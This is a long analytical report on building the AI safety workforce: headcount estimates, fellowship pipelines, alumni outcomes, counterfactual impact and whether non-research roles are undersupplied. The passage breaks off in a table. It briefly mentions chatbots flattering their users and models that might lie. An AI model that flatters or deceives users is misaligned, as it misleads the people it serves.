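# Building the AI safety workforce beyond technical research

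## What is AI safety field-building, and who works in the field?

AI safety is work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical research on AI systems, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, explaining how they work inside, or training them to behave as their makers intend. Another part is AI governance, the work on laws, standards, institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use AI. Field-building means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that the field can do more of this work. A field-builder may write a course, organise a conference, advise students on careers, or run a fellowship, which is a fixed-term training or work placement, usually paid and competitive.

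*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a wide range of examples, including MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors; the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI; university student groups; shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London; podcasts; and grants from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. The guide also counts an academic who trains dozens of students as building the field, even without that job title. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek (2026) observes that field-building overlaps a good deal with operations work, such as handling contracts, hiring and salaries. Both call for similar skills, she writes, but field-builders usually need to know the field better because they make more of the strategic decisions.

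Estimates of the size of the AI safety workforce depend on how the field is defined. 80,000 Hours uses "AI safety" for any work, technical or otherwise, on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) uses a narrower definition that covers only work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. It excludes work on the safety of self-driving cars and on bias in AI systems. Including that work would make the count much larger.

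### From a few dozen people to over a thousand

80,000 Hours reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, an increase it puts at 3,000%. It credits some of this growth to public interest in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of the rest to deliberate field-building. As evidence, it cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in how they chose their path. However, all the respondents had already joined the field, and Coefficient Giving pays for such projects. The survey is decent evidence that people take part in these projects before joining the field, but it doesn't show how many would have joined without them.

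The starting figure of a "few dozen" may also count only researchers. 80,000 Hours credits it to Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, and McAleese's 2022 post cites Todd for an estimate of about 100 researchers in AI safety groups, up from about 30 in 2017. If those 30 are the "few dozen", the comparison is between researchers in 2017 and a 2025 total that includes policy staff and campaigners. Counting only technical workers, the rise would be from about 30 to about 600, which is still twentyfold, or roughly 45% a year.

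### McAleese's two counts

The 2025 figure in the comparison comes from McAleese, who has twice counted the people working in the field. He published both counts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. That movement supplied much of the AI safety field's early money and staff. McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one.

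A 2022 estimate put the AI safety workforce at about 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. The totals before rounding were 277 (range 99 to 558) and 86 (range 41 to 203). They came from adding up estimates of how many people worked on AI safety at each organisation on a list, based on staff web pages, questions to people who worked there, authors' names scraped from publications, and LinkedIn.

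He repeated the exercise in September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. This time he found organisations through web searches and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that browses the web and compiles reports. He then checked their websites, team pages, LinkedIn and published work himself, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. He estimated that the field had about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, 1,100 in all.

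A few large entries account for much of the totals. McAleese's technical count includes 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body; 40 at the AI company Anthropic; and 31 at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the bloc's AI law, also with 50. How many of its officials work on catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and a different judgement could change the non-technical total by as much as a tenth.

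### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted curves to his 2025 data, which cover the years from 2010. An exponential curve best fitted the number of technical FTEs, with a constant growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate, the number doubles about every 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, at 24% a year.

McAleese found that a straight line fitted the growth of the non-technical side well, although growth picked up around 2023. He gives the line's growth rate as about 30% a year. This can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year and its percentage growth therefore falls as the field gets larger. The figure matches the annual rate that would take the field from 10 FTEs in 2010, the number his list implies, to the 2025 total.

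Dividing the final headcounts by the starting ones gives different growth rates. Technical FTEs grew from 300 to 600 in three years, which is 26% a year, or 30% with the unrounded numbers. Non-technical FTEs grew from 100 to 500, which is 71% a year. The difference has two main causes, which have opposite effects.

The fitted growth rate is probably too low, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had as many staff when it opened as it did in 2025. For example, the data include 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. This overstates the size of the field in its early years and so understates its growth. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, against about 50 in the data, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew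 steadily from zero, and got a growth rate of 28%. That model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted.

Division, however, probably gives too high a rate, because the 2025 list is much wider. It includes many organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese did not count then, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Adding up the 2025 entries for every organisation active in 2022 shows how large this effect is.

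| | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| McAleese's count in 2025 | 604 | 489 |
| Yearly growth between the counts | 30% | 78% |
| Total for 2022 according to the 2025 lists | 386 | 294 |
| Yearly growth from that total to 2025 | 16% | 18% |

(The printed non-technical list adds up to 489, but McAleese's text gives 500.) The last two rows understate growth because they count staff hired later as if they already worked at the organisations in 2022. The true rates lie between the two sets. For non-technical work, the gap is so wide that the fivefold rise from 100 to 500 should not be treated as a measurement of growth. The 2025 lists put the number of such workers in 2022 at close to 300, so much of the rise came from a longer list of organisations.

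The two technical counts also differ in whom they cover. In 2022 McAleese counted 80 people outside the listed organisations, including independent researchers, students and trainees he had identified individually from posts on a research forum. The 2025 list has no such entry, apart from a couple of named individuals.

### What the count leaves out and what it overstates

Readers found a number of faults in McAleese's count, and McAleese accepted several of them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out the most basic one: McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which left out others who work on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research full time without using the label or belonging to an organisation that does. The researcher also put the Center's technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10, and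 noted that the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that describe themselves as AI safety groups.

Broad institutes cause the opposite error, overcounting. McAleese gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A member of its staff replied that the figure covered wide-ranging work on AI ethics and the humanities, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of it concerned the governance of the most advanced systems. The 2022 count had drawn the same complaint from a reader who went through the non-technical entries, which then totalled 93, and arrived at about 55. McAleese deleted two organisations that had no full-time researchers and reduced the figures for several others, but additions elsewhere kept his total at 86.

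McAleese's treatment of companies is uneven. His non-technical list includes ten full-time equivalents in governance at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind, but none at Anthropic. For technical staff, he tried to include only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He counted 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, but another reader thought it had more than 40. McAleese acknowledged that companies may employ many people who work on safety part of the time and are not in the data.

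The first version also mistakenly listed Apart Research, which organises research sprints and fellowships, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The corrected version lists it once, with 30. The change is small relative to the total of about 600, but it suggests that the individual estimates are rough.

The technical figure is more likely too low than too high. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between his first count and his second, and inferred that the current total might also be too low, with the real number of technical workers 50 to 100% higher, between 900 and 1,200. This inference rests on a single revision. McAleese replied that part of the change came from his new assumption about staff numbers in earlier years, so the correction should be smaller than the reader suggested. It is harder to tell whether the non-technical figure is too high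 or too low, because the broad institutes inflate it while many omissions reduce it.

The field would be small even if the count were doubled. Todd estimated that over 100,000 people work on making AI more capable. McAleese thought that figure far too high, since he would include only those who advance the state of the art, but he did not doubt that they outnumber safety researchers. He compared the field to projects such as the sequencing of the human genome, which had about 3,000 researchers, and took these as a sign that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. His figures for these projects came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are only indicative. A reader objected that having too few people would be a much worse error than having too many.

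No reliable count for 2026 seems to exist. Zurek, who gathered published material on hiring in the field in late April 2026, named a 2023 estimate as the latest of high quality. Zurek also listed a full 2026 count, including advocates, field-builders, operations staff and leaders as well as researchers, among the information that somebody should publish. If technical work had kept growing at McAleese's rate of 21%, it would have reached about 730 FTEs in 2026, but this figure is extrapolated from a count with all the faults above and excludes non-technical work.

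### Technical work and research are different things

A second difficulty is mainly one of terminology. Kairos, an organisation that supports university AI safety groups, argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest talent gap had become a lack of generalists, people who run projects, programmes or organisations rather than specialise in one area of research. One premise is that only "a few hundred" people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. This seems at first to conflict with McAleese's figure of 500 non-technical FTEs.

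The two figures divide the field differently. McAleese sorted organisations by subject, with those that study AI systems on one list and those concerned with policy, governance or advocacy on the other. In 2022 he used "researcher" for anyone who works on AI safety. People who count fellowships sort programmes by the kind of job they prepare fellows for. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation estimated that the field would train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 others. The research total included policy fellowships such as the one at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. The table shows how each method would classify four workers.

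| Job | In McAleese's count | In counts of fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who tests AI models at METR | Technical | Research |
| Policy researcher at GovAI | Non-technical | Research |
| Programme manager at MATS | Technical | Non-research |
| Campaigner at Pause AI, an advocacy group | Non-technical | Non-research |

The second and third rows cause the confusion. McAleese counts policy researchers as non-technical, though they count as researchers elsewhere. A programme manager at MATS does no research, but MATS is on the technical list, so its staff count as technical. Zurek warns that many posts about hiring never define "research", which usually seems to mean technical research but may sometimes include legal or policy research.

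McAleese labelled each organisation by type, which allows a rough estimate of how many people do non-research work. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his list, 181 are at organisations he labelled "research" or "forecasting". Another 70 are at GovAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which he labelled "governance" but which mainly publish research. That leaves about 240 FTEs, most of whom campaign, advise governments or staff public bodies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has 15 FTEs and is labelled "research", but it makes grants. MATS, Constellation and LISA have 48 FTEs between them on the technical list, but much of their work is running programmes and offices. Adding both groups brings the non-research total to about 300.

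The real number is probably somewhat higher, because McAleese's lists omit 80,000 Hours, Kairos, the Tarbell Fellowship and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. This conversion also counts operations staff at research institutes as researchers. "A few hundred" is still a fair description and is compatible with 500 non-technical FTEs.

The premise's other figure, a few thousand researchers, fits McAleese's lists less well. After the same conversion, the lists contain roughly 800 technical and non-technical researchers, or fewer than three for every person in non-research work. A few thousand researchers to a few hundred others would be closer to ten to one. To reach a few thousand, one would have to include many of the academics and part-time contributors whom McAleese left out, or count people on short fellowships.

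## How have training programmes enlarged the pool of researchers?

Zurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that fellowships are the default way into AI safety research. A common route starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, followed by ARENA, a machine-learning engineering bootcamp, and SPAR, a programme of mentored research projects. MATS is often the last step before a first research job. People skip steps or take them in another order. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay gathered data on more than 600 alumni of such programmes and found 13 links between MATS and SPAR and seven between MATS and ARENA.

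### From a first course to a research job

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It now teaches online, and each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in a single intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with a course on where AI is heading and what it would take for things to go well, then specialise, for example in technical AI safety. BlueDot Impact also gives grants to people changing careers.

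ARENA teaches the programming needed for research on AI models. One former fellow told MATS that they would rather have attended a year later, because they had since learned more machine learning at ARENA.

Kairos runs SPAR, a mostly online programme that offers a first supervised research project. In autumn 2025 it had more than 300 mentees working with researchers from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations. Each round ends with a day when mentees present their projects.

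MATS pays people to do research full time. For summer 2026, it offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describes a similar five-month programme in Berkeley, with a stipend of $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing for fellows who run experiments on AI models.

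MATS selects applicants in several stages. Its unsigned working analysis of programme data, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. They first described their background and chose research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which left 1,991. Language models then graded these applications against written criteria. On the experimental research track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The 804 people who passed applied to individual mentors, who invited 519 to a test or interview and ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

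Other programmes are even more selective. Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many of these still leave places unfilled. She suspects that they lose good candidates more or less by chance, because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each.

Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded, in Zurek's summary, that experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations hire only juniors who can do useful work with little supervision. Many fellows therefore need more time to build a track record. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months. In August 2026, MATS also opened applications for a Residency of six to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year for experienced researchers. It is meant for people such as machine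 learning professors who want to move into AI safety, or researchers who want to start an organisation.

### What happened to the alumni

By August 2026, MATS counted over 630 researchers who had been through its programmes. Its best-known claim about what alumni did next comes from Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. When it had 446 alumni, he wrote that 80% of those from before 2025 worked on AI safety and 10% had founded AI safety organisations or teams. MATS was then taking about 100 fellows twice a year, so perhaps 250 of the 446 had taken part before 2025. On that rough estimate, his percentages amount to about 200 people working on AI safety and 25 founders. In an advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS applied both percentages to alumni in general, not just those from before 2025.

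Kidd did not explain how MATS arrived at the 80%, but an earlier report describes its method. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of these alumni, 72 replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Asked about their current work, 49% of respondents chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and control means preventing harm from systems that might not.) Another 29% chose "Conducting alignment research independently". MATS added the two percentages to get 78%.

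Independent research ranges from well-funded projects to unpaid work between job applications. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

The missing replies create more uncertainty. The 78% represents 56 people, and about 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from MATS, so the true share was probably below 78%. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each alumnus worked, which would avoid this problem. The later figure of 80% may come from that work.

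MATS ran another alumni survey in 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full time in AI safety. Clay also arrived at 80% for the alumni in his data, who came from several technical and governance fellowships. Both Clay and Zurek advise caution about that number, and Zurek expects lower rates from short or remote programmes.

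The 80% rate at MATS seems unlikely to hold for every programme. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them then worked in AI safety, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people from a single year, around three times the 600 technical workers McAleese counted in 2025. The real gap would be smaller, because some people complete more than one fellowship, some already have jobs in the field, and McAleese's count is probably too low, but the result still seems implausible.

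Introductory programmes move a much smaller share of their participants into AI safety roles. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000, or about 14%, now have full-time AI safety roles. BlueDot Impact makes clear that the 7,000 include people who studied biosecurity, so the share among those who studied AI may be higher. It also advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but that phrase could cover many jobs outside AI safety, and the figure excludes participants who never graduate. Kairos, which trained over 600 people in its first year through SPAR and its programmes for student organisers, says only that it helped "dozens" into AI safety roles.

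### What people in the field say influenced them

Alumni figures track a programme's participants after they take part, whereas Coefficient Giving's survey asked people in the field what had led them there. Asya Bergal describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She is a grantmaker on the Coefficient Giving team that ran the survey, partly to evaluate its own grants. The team funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many similar projects.

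The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of policy and technical organisations, and some promising people early in their careers, so not all of them had already joined the field. The survey covered global catastrophic risks in general. One open-ended question asked respondents to list the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, and some people wrote answers such as "my partner". Coefficient Giving staff sorted the answers into categories by hand. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

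| Influence | Respondents who named it among their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) |
| MATS | 6 (2%) |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 (2%) |

The 60% is therefore mostly evidence about student groups, careers advice and conferences. MATS and BlueDot hardly appear, partly because they were so new. According to Bergal, the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. The survey cannot show how much either programme matters today.

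Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in the sample. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and respondents who knew Coefficient Giving was running the survey may have had its grantees in mind. She gives no response rate. The survey also could not reach people who went to the same student groups and conferences but chose other careers.

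### How many careers did a programme add?

To estimate a programme's effect, one has to compare what its participants did with what they would have done otherwise:

careers added = participants × (share who join with the programme − share who would have joined without it)

A programme can measure the first share by following its alumni, but it has to estimate the second because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the course. BlueDot's first share is 14.3% (1,000 out of 7,000). The table shows the result for three assumptions about the second share.

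| Share who would have joined anyway | People who would have joined anyway | Careers added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 300 |
| 12.9% | about 900 | about 100 |
| 14% | 980 | 20 |

Shifting the assumption by four percentage points changes the answer by a factor of fifteen. No one knows the second share that precisely, so BlueDot's alumni numbers are consistent with either a large effect or a very small one.

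80,000 Hours chose a figure near the middle. It assumed that the courses had made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni with AI safety jobs "around 10% more likely" to join the field, and concluded that BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% applies only to the people who got jobs. If the courses had raised the chances of all 7,000 participants by ten percentage points, they would have added 700 careers. 80,000 Hours presents the 10% as a cautious assumption, which it may be, but it isn't based on data. The organisation also notes that a full calculation would include alumni who find jobs later, alumni who leave the field, and the work of the courses' discussion leaders.

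Even the lowest estimate in the table, 20 added careers, may be a good return on staff time. 80,000 Hours says BlueDot has a team of seven, so that would be almost three careers per staff member. Participants put in more time than staff. If all 7,000 finished a course of 25 to 40 hours, they spent 175,000 to 280,000 hours in total, or roughly 100 to 150 years of full-time work. That is small compared with the 1,000 years of work in 100 ten-year careers, but it is a substantial part of the 200 years in 20 such careers.

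The same formula gives a cost per added career for MATS. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. If 80% of fellows go on to AI safety work and 60% would have done so without MATS, a hundred extra fellows would add 20 careers, at about $200,000 each. If 75% would have done so anyway, they would add only five, at more than $800,000 each. These baselines are illustrative, but a high one is plausible because MATS picks one applicant in 18, and many applicants already have research experience and a strong interest in AI safety.

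A high placement rate is therefore an ambiguous sign. A fellowship can raise its rate by admitting people already committed to the field, whose plans it changes least. Zurek argues that a fellowship that takes less committed people will probably lose more of them, but has more room to make a difference to those who stay.

The formula also leaves out benefits other than new careers. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023, so by this measure the programme probably added nothing in his case. Yet he told Bergal that Apollo Research, the organisation he then founded to test AI models for deceptive behaviour, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". At MATS he developed Apollo's research plan and met some of its first staff. Programmes can also speed up people's work. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni told MATS that the programme had brought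 forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Whether a few months matter depends on how soon AI systems can do the research themselves. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top experts by about 2028, guessed that half of those who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best systems at research. Someone with this view would put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most such programmes are worthwhile even if advanced AI arrives soon.

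### Can BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field?

Nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in full-time roles would be about 90% of the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's count. One provider of short courses is very unlikely to have taught that much of the field, so the two figures probably measure different things.

McAleese's total is probably too low. In an interview on the BlueDot Impact blog, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot gave a higher estimate of two to three thousand people working full time on making AI go well. By that estimate, BlueDot's alumni would be between a third and a half of the field. The 1,000 may also include people in jobs that McAleese would have excluded, such as general AI policy posts in government.

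Alumni who work in AI safety did not necessarily get their jobs because of the course they took. Some may already have worked in the field when they enrolled, and others may have taken BlueDot's course on the way to a fellowship they would have applied for anyway. Programmes that share alumni can each count the same career as a success, so adding up the results of BlueDot, SPAR and MATS would overstate their combined effect.

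### Better evidence from people who were nearly admitted

The surge of interest in AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 makes it harder to judge the programmes' effect, because people who became worried about AI from the news might have found their way into the field without a course. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that 1,184 people completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, although the number fell in two of the rounds between. Kairos reported in 2025 that its applications had doubled with every round. The problem particularly affects BlueDot Impact, which trained 400 people in 2022 and 900 in 2023, so more than four-fifths of its 7,000 students must have started after that.

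Asking alumni what they would have done otherwise only partly solves the problem. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that one of their publications would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and people who enjoyed a programme and got a job through it are inclined to give it credit. One alumnus, however, would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

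A programme could better estimate its effect by comparing the last people it admitted with the first people it turned down. If applicants just above and just below the line are alike in ability and motivation, later differences in their careers are probably due to the programme. Economists use this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study scholarships and selective schools. In summer 2026, MATS had 126 people with offers and 63 on its waiting list, all of whom its mentors had thought good enough to rank. MATS could look up all 189 two years later, using public information so that the results did not depend on who answered a survey.

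The method works best when luck decides who falls on which side of the line, and luck seems to play a large part at MATS. The unsigned analysis in MATS (2026) found that what applicants submit accounts for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but across three cohorts they had almost no relation to those ratings. These results cover only admitted fellows, who differ less from one another than applicants do, so they somewhat understate how accurate selection is.

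One cohort would be too small to give a reliable answer. If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list ended up working in AI safety, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. MATS would therefore have to combine several cohorts. It would also have to compare applicants within each mentor's ranking, because each mentor has a different cut-off.

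The comparison group would also change over time. Some people on the waiting list get a place when someone else declines, and others reapply the next year or join Astra. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which would help someone decide whether to fund MATS but would be a poor measure of the value of fellowships as a whole. A cleaner experiment would be to draw lots among borderline applicants and ask those who lost to wait a year. BlueDot could easily do the same whenever a course had more suitable applicants than places.

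### Could more safety researchers speed up AI?

All of these calculations treat an added career as a gain. Some critics doubt this, because people who train in AI safety can end up making AI more powerful. They may take non-safety jobs at AI companies. Their research may make AI models more reliable and so easier to sell. Talk of how powerful AI could become may attract investors and founders as well as people who want to reduce the risks.

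80,000 Hours acknowledges the worry that AI safety work has sped up AI by drawing attention to its economic potential, and does not try to refute it. It replies that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid field-building, though they could still support the particular work they consider good. It also argues that field-building succeeds much more often than it goes wrong, but its reasons concern bad advice and poor first impressions, not the speed of AI progress. For example, it says people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them and rarely give up on the subject after one dull introduction.

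Commenters on Bergal's post debated the objection further. One argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of efforts to get people working on existential risk, and that if those companies count, field-building has probably done more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the benefits of the wider movement, such as a public record of having taken the danger seriously for years. One of them thought that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. The same commenter added that so much money now goes into AI that a training programme can do little to speed it up further.

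Another defence is that MATS could improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers even if half its participants went into capabilities. A commenter imagined 10,000 researchers who make AI more capable and 1,000 who work on safety. If MATS added 500 people to each group, which the commenter considered very pessimistic, there would be 7 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of 10. This argument works if the danger depends on the balance between the two groups. It is weaker for someone who thinks the main need is time, since the 500 extra capabilities researchers would make that workforce 5% larger and might bring dangerous systems sooner.

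In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities. MATS listed two more who replied after the data had closed. MATS reports that one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety. A later, less favourable figure comes from a commenter on Bergal's post, who called them "our alumni" and so presumably works at MATS. The commenter put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1.

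At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers can offset. The same commenter thought that one new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. This is a personal judgement, and critics who think much safety research itself speeds up AI would reject it. The damage from a capabilities hire also depends on whom the company would have hired instead. AI companies can pay millions of dollars and have many applicants, which suggests that they could usually find someone nearly as good. But 80,000 Hours argues that the best people in a field are far more productive than the next best. If that makes each excellent safety researcher valuable, it also makes losing one to capabilities work more harmful.

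Employers' names do not show how many alumni work on safety. Constellation lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the places where Astra's first fellows have AI safety roles, and BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but not how many of them work on safety. In the 2024 survey, people on safety teams at AI companies mostly chose the alignment category, so the 1.4% is much lower than the share of alumni at such companies. To answer the critics, programmes would need to publish which teams their alumni join and update the figures as people move between teams.

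## Why might the field need more people outside technical research?

Most training places in AI safety go to future researchers, and some people in the field think this is a mistake. They make four main arguments. First, research findings reduce risk only if companies and governments act on them. Second, the field has far fewer people who can make that happen than researchers. Third, AI may take over research before it takes over persuasion and management. Fourth, programmes that select everyone by research skill turn away people who would be better at other work. Each argument faces a serious objection, and there is also a strong case for putting research first.

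### Early calls to recruit from other professions

The argument about acting on findings goes back at least to 2022, when a doctoral student in law posted *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student had a first degree in AI and was studying AI-generated evidence in criminal cases, much of it deeply flawed. The technical faults looked easy to fix, and the organisations involved already knew how, but they didn't fix them because unsafe systems were quicker and cheaper to build. The student feared that even a perfect solution to alignment could go unused for the same reason, and asked for funding reserved for law, policy and social science. The student added that this work had to start early because law changes slowly. An English case of 1569 on slavery still affected rulings in 1763 and 1824.

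One commenter replied that money was not the problem, since Coefficient Giving had made more than $80 million in AI governance grants. The student accepted that the main shortage might be people. Another commenter suggested that the field had concentrated on technical work because some of its members expected that whoever first built an aligned AI could use it for one decisive act, such as disabling the world's AI chips, and would then hardly need governance. The commenter admitted that this was a stretch.

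Other forum writers proposed recruiting economists, who study why companies put short-term profit ahead of long-term risk, and political scientists, who could help design regulation. By mid-2023, prominent scientists had warned publicly about AI, and the British government had announced a summit on its safety. One writer then urged people in the field to spend less time on their own projects and more on building relationships with newly interested officials, journalists and academics, because these newcomers' first decisions would shape their later ones.

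Views about which people the field lacks have changed since 2022, when the argument was for members of other professions, many of whom would have done research in their own subjects. When Kairos and Constellation took up the argument in April 2026, they wanted generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. They grouped policy researchers with technical ones, as people the field had made progress in training. "More people outside technical research" can therefore mean more lawyers and economists who study AI, or more people who do no research at all.

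### Findings help only if someone acts on them

Suppose a researcher discovers how to detect when an AI model is lying. For this to reduce risk, someone has to persuade AI companies to try the method, engineers have to build it into their systems, and managers have to accept the cost. If a company refuses, legislators may have to write a requirement and officials may have to enforce it. Researchers can help with all of this, but people in other jobs would do most of the work.

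Kairos and Constellation think the field now needs more people outside technical research because more good technical and policy ideas are ready to use than governments and AI companies have the political will and coordination to carry out. They base this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 leaders of organisations. They don't list the ideas, so the claim is hard to check. They may well be right, but they have a stake in the claim, which they made while announcing the Generator Residency, their own three-month programme for generalists.

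The best objection to the view that the field needs more people outside technical research is that policy cannot require a safety method nobody has invented. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an account of experiments with AI agents at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a lack of human researchers is holding back alignment, and that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them.

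Both claims could be true, because a research direction is an open question and a ready-to-use idea is an answer, and the field may have plenty of each. It matters more whether the ready-to-use ideas address the worst dangers. Companies could probably do more with existing methods to stop chatbots from flattering their users, and advocates could press them to. But advocates can't press companies to adopt a method for checking the work of AI systems more capable than their checkers if nobody knows of one.

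The objection is weaker against policies that need no new method. Governments can require AI companies to report accidents, admit outside testers or protect their models from theft. They can also delay a release, which gives researchers more time. Even these policies depend partly on research, because a testing requirement is only as good as the tests. One commenter in 2022 worried about regulations that would add work without making AI safer, but noted that keeping governments from passing them would take policy people.

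### Is the scarcer kind of worker worth more?

The need for both kinds of work doesn't tell a funder which to add. Those who favour non-researchers point to the headcounts, which Kairos puts at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred others. When two kinds of work depend on each other, an extra person usually helps more on the side that has fewer people. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, shows how far this reasoning goes:

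output = R^a × N^(1−a)

R is the number of researchers and N is the number of everyone else in the field. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on research. If *a* is 0.7, increasing R by 1% raises output by about 0.7%, and increasing N by 1% raises it by about 0.3%.

Take 3,000 researchers and 300 others as an illustration. One per cent of the researchers is 30 people, who together add 0.7%. One per cent of the others is only three people, who together add 0.3%. Per person, the non-researchers add 4.3 times as much. In general:

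value of one more non-researcher, measured in researchers = (1 − a)/a × R/N

The table applies this to two sets of headcounts. The figures 800 and 300 are rough totals from re-sorting McAleese's lists by type of work.

| Value of *a* | With 3,000 researchers and 300 others | With 800 researchers and 300 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
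| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

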